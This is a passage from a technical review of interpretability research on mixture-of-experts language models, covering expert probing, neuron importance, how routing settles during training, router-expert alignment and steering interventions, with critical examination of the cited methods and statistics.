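and trains a simple classifier on the top $k$ neurons alone. If the classifier does well with $k = 1$, one neuron is enough to detect the concept. Herbst and colleagues report its F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of its positive answers that are right) and recall (the share of true cases it finds).

The mixture models scored higher in all four groups of concepts, and the gap was largest at $k = 1$, where their experts often scored close to perfect. OLMoE also beat OLMo-7B, a dense model from the same family that uses about seven times as many parameters per token. Mixtral, which activates the largest share of its experts, scored lowest among the mixture models but still above comparable dense ones. Herbst and colleagues conclude that sparse routing makes neurons less polysemantic. They plot the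 probing scores but don't tabulate them, so the exact gap is hard to recover.

The 58 concepts consist of 16 parts of speech, 12 features of LaTeX documents, 20 features of computer code and 10 surface properties, such as being all digits. None is a semantic category such as time or geography, so the result concerns grammar and format more than semantic specialisation.

The comparison may also favour mixture models, because Herbst and colleagues report only the best result for each concept and trained more probes on mixture models. For each $k$, they trained one probe per layer in a dense model, but one for every expert in every layer in a mixture model.

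| Model | Experts selected | Probes to choose from |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo-7B | dense | 32 |
| Qwen3-4B | dense | 36 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 2 of 8 | 256 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 4 of 32 | 768 |
| OLMoE | 8 of 64 | 1,024 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 8 of 128 | 6,144 |

Testing more probes makes it more likely that the best one scored well by luck, especially on small samples. Herbst and colleagues collected 5,000 tokens per concept and held back a quarter for testing, but each expert's probe used only the tokens that the router sent to that expert. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, that leaves about 78 test tokens for an average expert, compared with 1,250 for a dense layer. If every probe had a true accuracy of 85% and their errors were independent, the best of 36 probes would score about 87% on 1,250 tokens, while the best of 6,144 would score about 97% on 78 tokens. Choosing the best probe on one set of tokens and scoring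 it on another would remove this bias, but Herbst and colleagues don't describe doing this.

The router may inflate the scores further. The 5,000 tokens were half positive and half negative, but the tokens that reach a single expert may not be. If 95% of an expert's tokens are nouns, a classifier that always predicts "noun" gets an F1 score of 0.97 without using any neurons. Herbst and colleagues acknowledge that the router acts as a coarse filter, but they don't mention rebalancing the samples or comparing their results with this trivial classifier.

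The trend with routing sparsity has the same weakness, since the models with the sparsest routing also tend to have the most probes to choose from. Mixtral has the least sparse routing and the fewest experts, and it was the only model that Herbst and colleagues ran at reduced (8-bit) precision.

Taking the best expert is a reasonable way to test whether a model has a clean neuron for a concept anywhere, and Herbst and colleagues describe their scores as an upper bound. But their broader claim, that expert neurons are "consistently less polysemantic", is about typical neurons, which this method doesn't sample. It would be fairer to divide each dense layer into as many groups of neurons as the mixture model has experts, then search those groups in the same way.

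### Labels for whole experts

Herbst and colleagues next interpreted each expert as a whole. They ran two million tokens through the models and found the 32-token snippets in which each expert added most to the residual stream. They gave a language model, Gemini 3 Flash Preview, 20 of these snippets and the words the expert promoted, and had it write a one-sentence label. They then gave the same model the label and 20 new snippets, ten from this expert and ten from others in the same layer, and had it judge which ones fitted the label.

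They labelled every expert in eight layers of OLMoE and in three layers each of ERNIE-4.5-21B-A3B and Qwen3-30B-A3B. Most labels had F1 scores above 0.8, and those for Qwen often exceeded 0.9. A judge who accepted every snippet would score 0.67, so the labels are informative. But the labels describe an expert at its most active, because all the positive examples came from its 40 strongest snippets.

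The low-scoring labels were often too narrow. One OLMoE expert promotes ordinary verbs after words like "will" and "to", but a few striking examples led Gemini to describe the verbs as verbs of achievement. Every snippet that fitted this label belonged to the expert, but the label covered only one in ten of the expert's snippets, giving an F1 score of 0.18.

An explanation can also be wrong despite a high score. Gemini labelled another OLMoE expert as handling names and places from non-Western cultures, "especially Asian and African", and the label scored 0.88. Herbst and colleagues examined the expert more closely and concluded that it responds to letter patterns such as "iy", "az" and "uru", which are common in transliterated names. It was also active on "uru" in the website name GuruFocus, which suggests that it tracks spelling rather than meaning.

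To test whether the labels predict what an expert writes, they chose ten random experts in each of three OLMoE layers and had Gemini write 20 prompts for each, using only the expert's label. Each prompt had a trigger word, where the expert should activate, and a target word, which it should promote. For example, in "We need to address the elephant in the room", the second "the" is the trigger and "room" is the target. They then ranked all 64 experts in the layer by how much each directly raised the target's score.

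In most cases, the labelled expert ranked first or among the top eight. Ranking first is good evidence, since a random expert would do so about once in 64 attempts. Ranking in the top eight is weaker evidence because OLMoE selects only eight experts per token, so any selected expert that raises the target's score at all will be among them.

As a control, Herbst and colleagues tried the same experts on prompts written for other experts, and the router didn't select them in 80% of cases. But if the researchers checked only the trigger token, as the set-up suggests, a random expert would go unselected 87.5% of the time. The control therefore shows that the experts are not active on everything, but not that they avoid unrelated text.

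### Narrow tasks or narrow topics

Herbst and colleagues concluded from the labels that experts perform narrow tasks, such as completing chemical suffixes, continuing a phrase after "and", or closing LaTeX brackets, rather than acting as broad domain specialists or simple token processors. They supported this with a score that doesn't depend on labels. They grouped the vocabulary into between 10 and 5,000 clusters of related words, then measured how far each expert's distribution over the clusters differed from its layer's average, from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap). They computed the score separately for the tokens an expert received and the tokens it promoted.

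| OLMoE expert | Received, 10 clusters | Received, 5,000 | Promoted, 10 clusters | Promoted, 5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LaTeX brackets | 0.012 | 0.065 | 0.049 | 0.349 |
| Role-playing games | 0.028 | 0.102 | 0.106 | 0.417 |
| Letter patterns in names | 0.112 | 0.176 | 0.033 | 0.130 |

The first two experts receive a broad mix of tokens but promote a narrow set. Someone who looked only at the tokens routed to them would conclude that they hardly specialise, but their outputs show that they do. The third expert shows the opposite pattern.

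In OLMoE's late layers, the scores for promoted tokens were much higher with 5,000 clusters than with 10. Herbst and colleagues take this as evidence that experts specialise in narrow tasks rather than broad domains. But finer clusters tend to raise the score of any specialised expert, even one for all of biology, because splitting a cluster can reveal differences but not hide them. The low scores with 10 clusters are better evidence that the experts are not broad.

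An expert can also specialise narrowly in a topic rather than a task. Herbst and colleagues describe the second expert in the table as wholly dedicated to role-playing games, yet its scores follow the same pattern as those of the expert that closes brackets. Another expert, in Qwen, handles the administrative geography of Iran. The evidence favours narrow specialisation in late layers, but the score can't show whether an expert specialises in a topic or a task.

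### Domain neurons spread across experts

A label for a whole expert assumes that its neurons work towards a common function. Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries*, dropped that assumption and ranked individual neurons. For neuron $i$ of expert $e$, write $a_i^e(t)$ for its activation on token $t$, $p^e(t)$ for the router's weight on the expert, and $w_i^e$ for the vector the neuron writes. Its importance for a set of texts $D$ is

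$$I_i^e(D) = \lVert w_i^e\rVert \sqrt{\sum_{t \in D} \big(p^e(t)\,a_i^e(t)\big)^2}.$$

If a neuron has activations of 3 and 4 on two tokens, the router gives its expert a weight of 0.5 on both tokens, and the neuron's write vector has length 2, then the neuron's importance is $2 \times \sqrt{1.5^2 + 2^2} = 5$.

Zhou and colleagues scored the neurons of six models on nine groups of text covering chat, mathematics, medicine, Chinese and code. For each group, they selected the highest-scoring 6.25% of neurons in every layer. Two separate samples from the same group shared 58–74% of these neurons, compared with 15–24% for samples from different groups and 6.25% for random sets.

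These neurons were concentrated in some experts but did not fill them. Zhou and colleagues picked out the neurons that ranked highly for only one group, then looked for experts that held more than a proportional share of them. For a typical group, 13–23% of a layer's experts met this test, and together they held 66–83% of the group's exclusive neurons. The router also tended to send these experts more of the matching text. But the same experts held important neurons for other groups, which could explain why researchers who compare routing between domains find preferences but no clear boundaries.

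Zhou and colleagues tested whether routing or vocabulary alone could explain the pattern. If routing were the only cause, an expert's neurons would keep the same order of importance for every kind of text, and the sets for different groups would share 29–49% of their neurons. That is 1.6 to 3.2 times the observed overlap, depending on the model. They also repeated the analysis using only the 6 to 11 tokens that occurred in every sample. The gap between same-group and cross-group overlap was still 74–91% as large, so the differences depend mostly on the tokens' context. However, both samples for a group came from the same collections of documents, so some neurons may respond to a dataset's style instead of its subject.

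They then silenced the top 10% of neurons for one group at a time. Without the code neurons, all six models scored close to zero on two programming tests, and without the mathematics neurons they scored at most about 1% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Silencing a random 10% of neurons lowered scores by at most 16 percentage points on any test. The models clearly need these neurons, but Zhou and colleagues ran only the tests that matched the silenced group. Their results therefore don't show that a model without its code neurons can still do mathematics, and silencing the most active neurons may damage everything the model does.

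Neuron rankings also changed more during training than expert rankings. Between neighbouring pre-training checkpoints, the median rank correlation was 0.939 for neurons and 0.990 for experts in OLMoE, and 0.842 and 0.916 in OpenMoE. Neurons changed rank even when almost no text moved between experts. Part of this difference is expected, because an expert's total averages out fluctuations in its many neurons. Over all of OLMoE's pre-training, the average correlation fell to 0.34 for neurons and 0.43 for experts, so expert rankings were stable only over short intervals. After pre-training, the rankings changed mainly during supervised fine-tuning, when a model learns from example answers, and hardly at all in later stages.

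If neurons are a better unit than experts, removing unimportant neurons should do less harm than removing unimportant experts. Zhou and colleagues pruned neurons in two ways. RAMPr-L keeps the neurons with the highest total importance across all kinds of text, while RAMPr-D first gives each kind equal weight and keeps neurons that matter to any of them. With 75% of neurons left, the models retained 90–98% of their original performance on average. Average scores on 11 tests allowed two comparisons with REAP, a method that removes whole experts.

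| Model and share kept | Unpruned | REAP | RAMPr-L | RAMPr-D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.7-Flash, 75% | 74.70 | 68.99 | 67.86 | 71.90 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, 50% | 78.45 | 60.77 | 52.66 | 40.18 |

Neuron pruning did better in the first comparison with one of its two rules and worse in the second with both, so we can't tell from the pruning test which unit is better. The results also depend on the text used to rank the neurons. When Zhou and colleagues used RAMPr-L to remove half of Qwen3's neurons, ranking them on all the kinds of text, the model solved 4% of the problems in MBPP, a test of Python programming. It solved 66.8% when they ranked the neurons on text-generation data alone.

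## How specialisation forms during training

To learn when and why a model's experts came to differ, researchers compare checkpoints, the copies developers save during training, or train several models under different rules. They can't learn this from the finished model's weights.

### When routing settles

*OpenMoE* followed two tokens, "ed" and "an", through successive checkpoints and found that each kept going to almost the same experts. This pattern held when the share of computer code in the training data fell from about 52% to 20%, and when the training objective changed. The paper called this early routing learning. It suggested that an expert trained on a token handles it better than one that has never received it, so sending the token to a new expert raises the loss, and training reverses the change. But two common word fragments are weak evidence about a whole vocabulary, and the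 paper compared their routing only in charts, without measuring the overlap.

*OLMoE* (2024) supplied a measure, router saturation. For each of $n$ tokens, it compares the $k$ experts that the router selects at a checkpoint, $\mathcal{T}_j^{\text{now}}$, with those it selects at the end of training, $\mathcal{T}_j^{\text{end}}$:

$$\text{saturation} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\frac{\lvert \mathcal{T}_j^{\text{now}} \cap \mathcal{T}_j^{\text{end}}\rvert}{k}.$$

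Saturation is the share of expert choices during training that match the final model's choices on the same data. OLMoE selects eight of 64 experts, so random choices would match 12.5% of the time. Saturation reached up to about 60% after 1% of pre-training, or 20 billion tokens, and up to about 80% after 40%. At the 1% mark, about five of the eight experts matched in the most settled layers, although the paper describes the model as already using the same eight experts as at the end. Later layers settled sooner, and the first layer was much slower than the rest.

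In *FLAME-MoE* (2025), saturation also rose steeply within the first few thousand steps, and most layers passed 70% by the midpoint of training. OLMoE's choice of top-ranked expert took longer to stabilise than its full set of eight, whereas FLAME-MoE's higher-ranked choices matched its final ones more closely than its lower-ranked choices did. Jha, Li and colleagues also concluded in *Data Scarcity and Model Sparsity* (2026) that routing stabilises early, based on experiments with models of up to 8.5 billion total parameters.

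Routing that settles early doesn't mean that experts specialise early, because an expert can keep learning from the same tokens. The shifting neuron rankings in Zhou and colleagues' study suggest that experts do keep learning in this way.

### Why a router and its experts align

Ahrac, Hochwald and Geva (2026), in *Routers Learn the Geometry of Their Experts*, derived a reason for routers and experts to match. Take one neuron in expert $i$, with read vector $d$. The training loss $L$ depends on $d$ only through the dot product $d \cdot x$, so by the chain rule its gradient is a number times the token's vector. The same is true of the expert's router vector $w_i$, which affects the loss only through the score $w_i \cdot x$:

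$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial d} = \delta\,x, \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial w_i} = \gamma\,x.$$

The numbers $\delta$ and $\gamma$ differ, but both vectors move along the line of $x$. If softmax covers only the selected scores, working out the second number gives

$$\gamma = p_i\; g\cdot\big(E_i(x) - y\big),$$

where $p_i$ is the expert's weight, $y$ is the layer's output and $g$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to that output. Training moves against the gradient. The router vector therefore moves towards the token if the expert's own output would lower the loss more than the current blend, and away from it otherwise.

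In the worked example from the first section, the token $(2, 1)$ went to experts 1 and 2, which computed $(0, 2)$ and $(4, -1)$. Suppose the loss falls when the second number of the output rises, so $g = (0, -1)$. Then $\gamma$ is −0.59 for expert 1 and 0.59 for expert 2. With a step size of 0.1, $w_1$ moves from $(1, 0)$ to about $(1.12,\ 0.06)$, towards the token, and $w_2$ moves from $(0, 1)$ to about $(-0.12,\ 0.94)$, away from it.

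When the router doesn't select an expert for a token, neither the expert nor its router vector receives a gradient from that token. Over many steps, the router vector and the neuron's read vector each become their starting value plus a weighted sum of the same tokens, the ones the expert processed. Ahrac and colleagues call this geometric coupling.

An expert's router vector and its neurons can point in different directions even though they accumulate the same tokens, because the weights in the two sums can differ in size and sign. If an expert has processed the tokens $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$, its router vector might accumulate them with weights 2 and 1, giving $(2, 1)$, while a neuron accumulates them with weights 1 and −2, giving the perpendicular vector $(1, -2)$. AdamW, the usual optimiser, also rescales each coordinate separately. Ahrac and colleagues accept that their derivation motivates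 alignment without guaranteeing it. The derivation also assumes that unselected experts have a weight of exactly zero inside the softmax. In a model that keeps its original softmax weights, as Switch Transformers does, every token moves every router vector.

The argument also applies to cosine routers, except that the gradient there is the part of the token's direction perpendicular to the centroid, so it turns the centroid towards the token or away from it. Gradient coupling therefore gives a reason to expect a link between an ST-MoE expert's centroid and its read vector. It gives no such reason for the write vector, because that vector's gradient is a multiple of $g$, not of the token.

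### Testing the alignment

If router and expert are aligned, an expert should respond more strongly to tokens for which the router gives it a high score. Ahrac and colleagues measured the response as the length of the vector of dot products that an expert's neurons compute. They measured this for both of each neuron's read vectors, called gate and up. On the last token of 1,000 Wikipedia titles, higher scores were associated with stronger responses in OLMoE, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Qwen3-30B-A3B.

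That test covered only selected experts. Comparing them with unselected experts on the same tokens gave mixed results. The differences are measured in standard deviations and averaged over layers.

| Model | Gate difference | Layers above zero | Up difference | Layers above zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMoE | +0.471 | 16 of 16 | +0.292 | 16 of 16 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | +0.166 | 48 of 48 | −0.014 | 13 of 48 |
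| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | +0.008 | 22 of 40 | +0.281 | 39 of 40 |

They also trained a one-billion-parameter model from scratch on about 94 billion tokens, balancing it with the bias method rather than a penalty. The correlation between score and response rose early and then partly declined. It stayed above the level they found when they paired router vectors with the wrong experts, so it can't be explained simply by some tokens raising every score and every response. OLMoE's correlations also fell after step 20,000 of 1.2 million, but remained positive. If router and expert only accumulated a common history, the correlation should hold or grow, so something outside the derivation must reduce it.

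Ahrac and colleagues tested whether experts in OLMoE use the information that the router uses to select them. In one layer at a time, they kept the selection fixed but removed the part of each selected expert's input that lay along its router vector. For comparison, they did the same with 32 other directions taken from the expert's weights. In 15 of 16 layers, removing the router's direction raised the loss by 1.6 to 54 times the median increase for the other directions. In the remaining layer, the loss fell slightly. The router's direction was the most damaging of the 33 to remove in only one layer, but it was among the top five in 14, so it is important for most experts.

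### What load balancing does to router vectors

The standard balancing penalty uses every expert's average probability, so each token moves every router vector along the token's vector $x$, including those of experts the router didn't select. Token vectors within a layer share a component, and Ahrac and colleagues predicted that all the router vectors would absorb it. They trained a second one-billion-parameter model with the penalty. In three layers, the average cosine between two router vectors was 0.63, 0.63 and 0.57, compared with 0.32, 0.18 and 0.13 in the model balanced by biases. The penalised run also included a second loss that discourages large scores, so the balancing penalty may not account for the whole gap.

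They conclude that the penalty breaks the coupling, but this measurement alone does not establish that. Router vectors can be similar and still distinguish experts well. Suppose two experts have the router vectors $(3, 1)$ and $(3, -1)$, whose cosine is 0.8. The token $(1, 1)$ scores 4 and 2. Without the shared part, $(3, 0)$, the vectors would point in opposite directions and the scores would be 1 and −1. The difference is 2 in both cases, and softmax depends only on differences, so the router makes the same choice with the same weights. OLMoE's training used the same kind of penalty, yet in every layer its selected experts respond more strongly than the others.

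### A router made of averages

If router vectors mostly summarise the tokens their experts receive, it should be possible to replace them with averages. Ahrac and colleagues built a cosine router with no trained parameters. After each training step, it updates the centroid of expert $i$ with the average $\bar{x}_i$ of the tokens just sent there:

$$c_i \leftarrow 0.99\,c_i + 0.01\,\bar{x}_i.$$

The paper calls this a K-Means router, after the clustering algorithm. The router adds a bias to each cosine to keep the load even across experts. A model with the same one-billion-parameter design was trained with this router on 50 billion tokens and tested on C4, a collection of web text.

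| Router | Trained parameters | Perplexity on C4 | Excess load on busiest expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, with penalty | 590,000 | 20.54 | 52.6% |
| Linear, with biases | 590,000 | 20.40 | 8.4% |
| K-Means, with biases | 0 | 21.01 | 3.7% |

The K-Means router's loss was 0.061 higher than the bias-balanced linear router's on the rarest tenth of tokens, and no higher on the most frequent. Ahrac and colleagues infer that tracking averages is a substantial part of what trained routers learn. But similar perplexity doesn't show that the routers choose similar experts. Ternovtsii and Bilak's model also came within about 3% of its trained counterpart's perplexity, although its positions were random and fixed and so couldn't track averages. The K-Means router is more useful as an example of a geometry that people can read, because each centroid is defined as a running average of the inputs its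 expert receives.

### Training the alignment directly

Lv, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Coupling Experts and Routers in Mixture-of-Experts via an Auxiliary Loss*, consider the natural alignment too weak and add a term to the training objective that enforces it, the expert-router coupling (ERC) loss. It treats each router vector as a stand-in for the tokens its expert receives. For a layer with $n$ experts, the computation has three steps:

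1. Multiply each entry of each router vector by a random number close to 1. This imitates the variety of real tokens, and a limit on the noise keeps the result closer to its own router vector than to any other.
2. Feed each of the $n$ results into the gate vectors of all $n$ experts, and record the length of each response. This gives $n^2$ numbers, where $M[i,j]$ is the response of expert $j$ to the stand-in for expert $i$.
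3. Penalise every case in which $M[i,j]$ or $M[j,i]$ exceeds $\alpha M[i,i]$, for $j \neq i$.

The formula is

$$L_{\text{ERC}} = \frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{j\neq i}\Big(\max\big(M[i,j]-\alpha M[i,i],\,0\big) + \max\big(M[j,i]-\alpha M[i,i],\,0\big)\Big).$$

The first term requires each stand-in to activate its own expert more than any other. The second requires each expert to respond more to its own stand-in than to any other. For example, suppose experts 1 and 2 respond to the first stand-in with 4 and 3, and to the second with 5 and 6. With $\alpha = 1$, only one comparison fails, because expert 1 responds more to the second stand-in (5) than to its own (4), and the loss is 1/4. With $\alpha = 0.5$, three comparisons fail and the loss rises to 1.5.

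The loss adds computation that depends on the number of experts, not the number of tokens. With 256 experts, each layer needs 65,536 responses per step, while a batch contains three million tokens. Training slowed by 0.2–0.8%, and the finished model runs at its normal speed because it doesn't use the loss.

Lv and colleagues first trained models with three billion parameters and 64 experts per layer, and the loss raised average accuracy across ten tests. They then trained models with 15 billion parameters and 256 experts, where the loss raised scores on all eight benchmarks by 0.4 to 2.2 points. MMLU rose from 63.2 to 64.6 and GSM8K from 45.2 to 45.8. The gains are consistent but small, and the comparison does not show how much scores vary between training runs.

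Lv and colleagues' ordinary three-billion-parameter model violated the constraints badly. In its last layer, at least one response was more than four times as large as the matched response it should have stayed below. They took this as evidence of very weak coupling, which seems to conflict with Ahrac and colleagues' results, but the two tests measured different things. Ahrac and colleagues standardised each expert's responses and compared tokens, whereas Lv and colleagues compared raw responses between experts, so an expert with large weights could violate the constraints by responding strongly to everything. The largest violation is also the worst of 4,032 pairs in a layer. The results do conflict on the effect of the balancing penalty. The ordinary model used it, yet its router vectors had an average absolute cosine of only 0.15, so the penalty doesn't always make them similar.

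The constant $\alpha$ controls how similar experts may be. When $\alpha$ is 1, an expert's own stand-in only has to get the largest response. When it is 0, no other expert may respond to that stand-in at all. Lv and colleagues measured the effect with the noise limit from step 1, which is half the distance from a router vector to its nearest neighbour, divided by the vector's length. This limit rose as they lowered $\alpha$ from 1.0 to 0.4. The best value of $\alpha$ was 1 with 64 experts and 0.5 with 256, which suggests that experts can be narrower when a layer has more of them.

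"Specialisation" here means that experts respond selectively to different regions of the token space. Lv and colleagues did not label the experts, so we can't tell whether those regions correspond to meanings.

### SRA's bandpass loss

SRA, Ternovtsii and Bilak's cosine-routed model with full-sized experts, reached its specialisation through two other training rules. The first is a balancing penalty that applies only when an expert's average routing probability $P_i$ leaves a set range:

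$$L_{\text{band}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Big[\max(0,\,P_{\min}-P_i)^2 + \max(0,\,P_i-P_{\max})^2\Big].$$

With 256 experts, an even share of the probability is 0.39%, and the range is 0.05% to 0.40%. This range is strict because the probabilities must add up to 100%, so at most six experts can be at the minimum while the others stay within the maximum. But the penalty is tiny as printed. Even if one expert received all the probability, the penalty would add about 0.0016 to a training loss of about 2.5. It could still shape the anchors in the one-expert phase, because AdamW enlarges small corrections.

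An expert may have an even share of probability and still receive no tokens, for instance if it always ranks fifth when the router selects four. Ternovtsii and Bilak therefore count dead experts, those that receive no tokens. In *Cosine-Similarity Routing with Semantic Anchors for Interpretable Mixture-of-Experts Language Models*, they credit the bandpass loss with cutting dead experts from 30–32% to 0–6%. However, the 30–32% figures come from models with different numbers or sizes of expert, and the model with 30% already used an early version of the loss. A fairer comparison, with 128 experts in each of four layers, tested the bandpass loss against an older penalty on the variance of the experts' probabilities. It was run with and without padding, the blank tokens that fill short texts up to a standard length.

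| Penalty | Padding | Dead experts (of 512) | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variance | counted | 59 | 13.40 |
| Variance | ignored | 46 | 13.28 |
| Bandpass | counted | 96 | 13.19 |
| Bandpass | ignored | 29 | 13.04 |

The bandpass loss reduced the number of dead experts only when the researchers also ignored padding, which made up about 24% of each batch. When they counted padding, the loss left more experts dead than the variance penalty did.

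### Starting with one expert per token

The second rule changes the number of selected experts during training. Ternovtsii and Bilak's main schedule selects one expert per token at first and four from the third epoch (pass through the data) onward. They reason that an expert selected alone has to become useful by itself, whereas starting with several often leaves many experts unused. They compared schedules using 256 experts per layer.

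| Experts selected | Dead experts | Perplexity | Internal Cohesion | External Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, then 2 | 16% | 12.88 | 0.223 | 0.358 |
| 1, then 2, then 4 | 1% | 12.66 | 0.217 | 0.357 |
| 1, then 4 | 0–6% | 12.57 | 0.227 | 0.363 |
| 2, then 4 | 0% | 12.52 | 0.221 | 0.328 |

The last row contradicts the claim about unused experts, because starting with two selected experts left none unused. The number selected at the end seems to matter more. All seven schedules tested, including three with 128 experts, change the number selected during training, so the results can't show whether changing it is better than keeping it fixed.

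Starting with one expert was associated with higher External Purity, and models with 128 experts showed the same gap. Internal Cohesion barely changed. Vocabulary entropy, the automatic metric that best matched the judges' scores, was consistent with the purity result. It was 0.330 for the schedule that began with one expert and 0.384 for the one that began with two, so experts trained on the first schedule received a narrower set of tokens. Linear-routed models showed a similar difference, which suggests that the schedule, not the cosine router, causes it. The full census by language-model judges covered only models that began with one expert, so it can't confirm that people would find those experts more coherent.

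### Balanced use against specialisation

Balancing rules limit how much text each expert receives but not what kind. They conflict with specialisation because concepts differ in frequency. If a layer selects one of 256 experts per token and spreads the load evenly, a word that makes up 5% of the text has to be divided among about 13 experts. A single expert would have room for about 39 topics that each make up 0.01%. Strict balance would therefore produce duplicate experts for common words and polysemantic ones for rare subjects, even with a perfect router.

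In these experiments, load balance and specialisation don't simply trade off against each other. In SRA, perplexity improved as the ceiling came closer to an even share. Ahrac and colleagues' bias-balanced model had a more even load, more distinct router vectors and slightly lower perplexity than the penalised one. Lv and colleagues' ERC loss made experts more selective while hardly changing the load. Once routing has settled, a penalty may be unnecessary. OLMoE's developers dropped it when they fine-tuned the model on example answers, and the load on those answers stayed about as even as before. The model's average score was 54.0 without the penalty and 52.8 with it.

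Specialisation may harm performance when training data are scarce. Jha and colleagues found that mixture models began to suffer when training repeated the same text four times, whereas dense models of 80 million parameters tolerated about eight repetitions. By 32 repetitions, the dense models performed better. Jha and colleagues attribute this to early routing, since each expert then trains on a small, nearly fixed share of the tokens and memorises it, and they report that specialisation correlates with overfitting. However, total size may account for much of the effect, because in their own comparisons a dense model with 200 million parameters and no router degraded about as fast as mixture models with 158 and 244 million parameters in total.

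*Advancing Expert Specialization for Better MoE* (Guo, Lu and colleagues, 2025) proposed a loss to make experts' outputs differ. As Lv and colleagues describe it, the loss pushes the outputs of the experts selected for a token towards being perpendicular. They object that perpendicular outputs are easy to find in a space with many dimensions and don't limit how strongly an expert responds to a token. Two experts that always wrote $(0, 2)$ and $(4, 0)$, whatever they read, would satisfy the loss without distinguishing between tokens. Lv and colleagues also point out that the evidence for such losses comes from fine-tuning, so it doesn't establish that more specialisation is always better. In their own pre-training runs with 64 experts, accuracy fell when they made $\alpha$ too strict, although every setting from 0.4 to 1 still beat the ordinary model.

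## Steering, blocking and rewriting experts in a cosine-routed model

If a label such as "temporal sequence" describes an expert correctly, interfering with that expert should have predictable effects. Ternovtsii and Bilak tested such predictions on trained copies of ST-MoE, their model with 1,024 single-neuron experts in each layer, using four interventions that needed no further training. For three of them, they mainly measured the total probability that the model gave to next words from a category, such as words about time. The tests covered ten categories, eight from the manual sorting of experts and two from the automatic clustering.

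| Intervention | What changes | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| Knockout | Part of the expert computation disappears | Predictions shift by a KL divergence of up to 0.47 |
| Steering | The token's position moves towards a centroid | Time words rise by 321% (median of 44 prompts) |
| Suppression | The router can no longer select an expert | Place words fall by 23%, number and discourse words hardly change |
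| Rewriting | An expert gets a different write vector | The target category's probability roughly halves |

### Knockout

A knockout compares the model's predictions with and without some component. The KL divergence measures how far the predictions move. If $P(t)$ is the original probability of token $t$ and $Q(t)$ the probability after the knockout, the usual form is

$$D(P \,\Vert\, Q) = \sum_t P(t)\,\log\frac{P(t)}{Q(t)}.$$

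It is zero when nothing changes. At 0.47, the largest value reported, the altered model assigns about 37% less probability to the original model's predictions than the original model does, on geometric average.

KL divergence does not depend on what the words mean. Suppose an intervention raises the total probability of time words from 0.17 to 0.49 and shrinks all other probabilities in proportion. The divergence is 0.22, and it would be the same if punctuation marks had risen from 0.17 to 0.49 instead. A knockout measured this way can therefore show that a component matters, but not that its label is right.

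The models depend heavily on their experts as a group. When Ternovtsii and Bilak set all expert outputs to zero, perplexity rose from 33.9 to 494.5 in the Wide model and from 34.6 to 846.9 in the Deep model. Some of this increase may occur because later layers receive vectors unlike those in training. The experts' contribution also varies by layer. In Wide, the norm of their combined output was 72% of the attention output's norm in layer 3 but only 14.5% in layer 7, the last layer. Dictionary labels are most reliable in late layers, so the experts that are easiest to interpret may be among those that add least to the residual stream.

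Ternovtsii and Bilak also used the knockout results to design a new model. They gave the layers with the largest effects up to four routing passes and the others one or two, for a total of 17 passes instead of Deep's 24. The retrained model reached a perplexity of 34.59, against 34.62 for Deep. The knockouts may have identified the right layers, but a different allocation might have done as well, since all their learned cosine designs had perplexities between 33.93 and 34.72.

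### Steering a token towards a centroid

Steering acts on the token's position in the 64-dimensional routing space and leaves every expert's parameters alone. Write $p$ for the position, $c_t$ for the target's centroid and $\lambda$ for the strength of the push. The steered position is

$$p' = \frac{p + \lambda c_t}{\lVert p + \lambda c_t \rVert}.$$

Since $p$ and all the centroids have length 1, the new cosine with any expert $j$ is

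$$\cos\theta'_j = \frac{\cos\theta_j + \lambda\,(c_t \cdot c_j)}{\sqrt{1 + \lambda^2 + 2\lambda\cos\theta_t}}.$$

Suppose a token has a cosine of 0.1 to the target and 0.5 to a rival whose centroid is perpendicular to the target's. At strength 1, the denominator is $\sqrt{2.2}$, or about 1.48, so the target's cosine becomes $1.1/1.48 = 0.74$ and the rival's becomes $0.5/1.48 = 0.34$. With a temperature of 30, the target then outweighs the rival by $e^{30 \times 0.4045}$, or roughly 190,000 to 1. Before the push, the rival outweighed the target by about 160,000 to 1.

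| Strength | Cosine with target | Cosine with rival | Target's weight to rival's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 1 to 160,000 |
| 0.25 | 0.33 | 0.47 | 1 to 71 |
| 0.5 | 0.52 | 0.43 | 13 to 1 |
| 1 | 0.74 | 0.34 | 190,000 to 1 |
| 2 | 0.90 | 0.22 | 930 million to 1 |

These values are calculated from the formula, not measured. They suggest that steering takes effect abruptly as strength increases. For this token, the two experts have equal weight at a strength of 0.4, and most of the change happens between 0.25 and 0.5. By strength 1, the target has practically all the weight, so increasing the strength further changes little. The strength at which the target overtakes the other expert differs between tokens, so an average over many prompts could still rise gradually.

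The push could also favour experts whose centroids are close to the target's. If another expert's centroid had a cosine of 0.95 with the target's and the same starting cosine of 0.1 with the token, that expert would get a bit over a third of the target's weight at strength 1. If its cosine with the target's centroid were 0.5 instead, it would get almost nothing. Steering therefore mostly tests one expert, unless the target has very close neighbours.

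It doesn't control how that expert responds, however, which depends on the expert's read vector. If the read vector's dot product with the token is negative, the expert will push slightly against its own label. Ternovtsii and Bilak report that steering raised the target probability in 98% of tests, or 43 of 44 prompts. The temporal expert therefore seems to respond in the right direction on almost all of these prompts, which its centroid and write vector alone could not have guaranteed.

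Testing on 44 prompts makes the temporal effect dependable, but it doesn't show how many of the model's 8,192 experts can be steered. Other categories responded less. Ternovtsii and Bilak steered towards only seven of the automatically discovered clusters, and the strongest effect among these was +84%, for small integers. Legal and military words rose by 19–20%, and the effect was also weak for social and scientific words. Ternovtsii and Bilak suggest that content relevant to safety may be spread over more experts. That might explain the results for law and war, but it is a less natural explanation for science.

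Measuring a narrow expert against a broad word list could produce the same result. Suppose the words an expert promotes make up a tenth of the total probability of legal words, and steering triples their probability. The category's total probability then rises by only 20%, even though the expert has a large effect on the words in its own dictionary entry. To separate the two explanations, researchers could measure the expert's top words apart from the rest of the category, or steer towards several legal experts in different layers.

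### Four sizes for one effect

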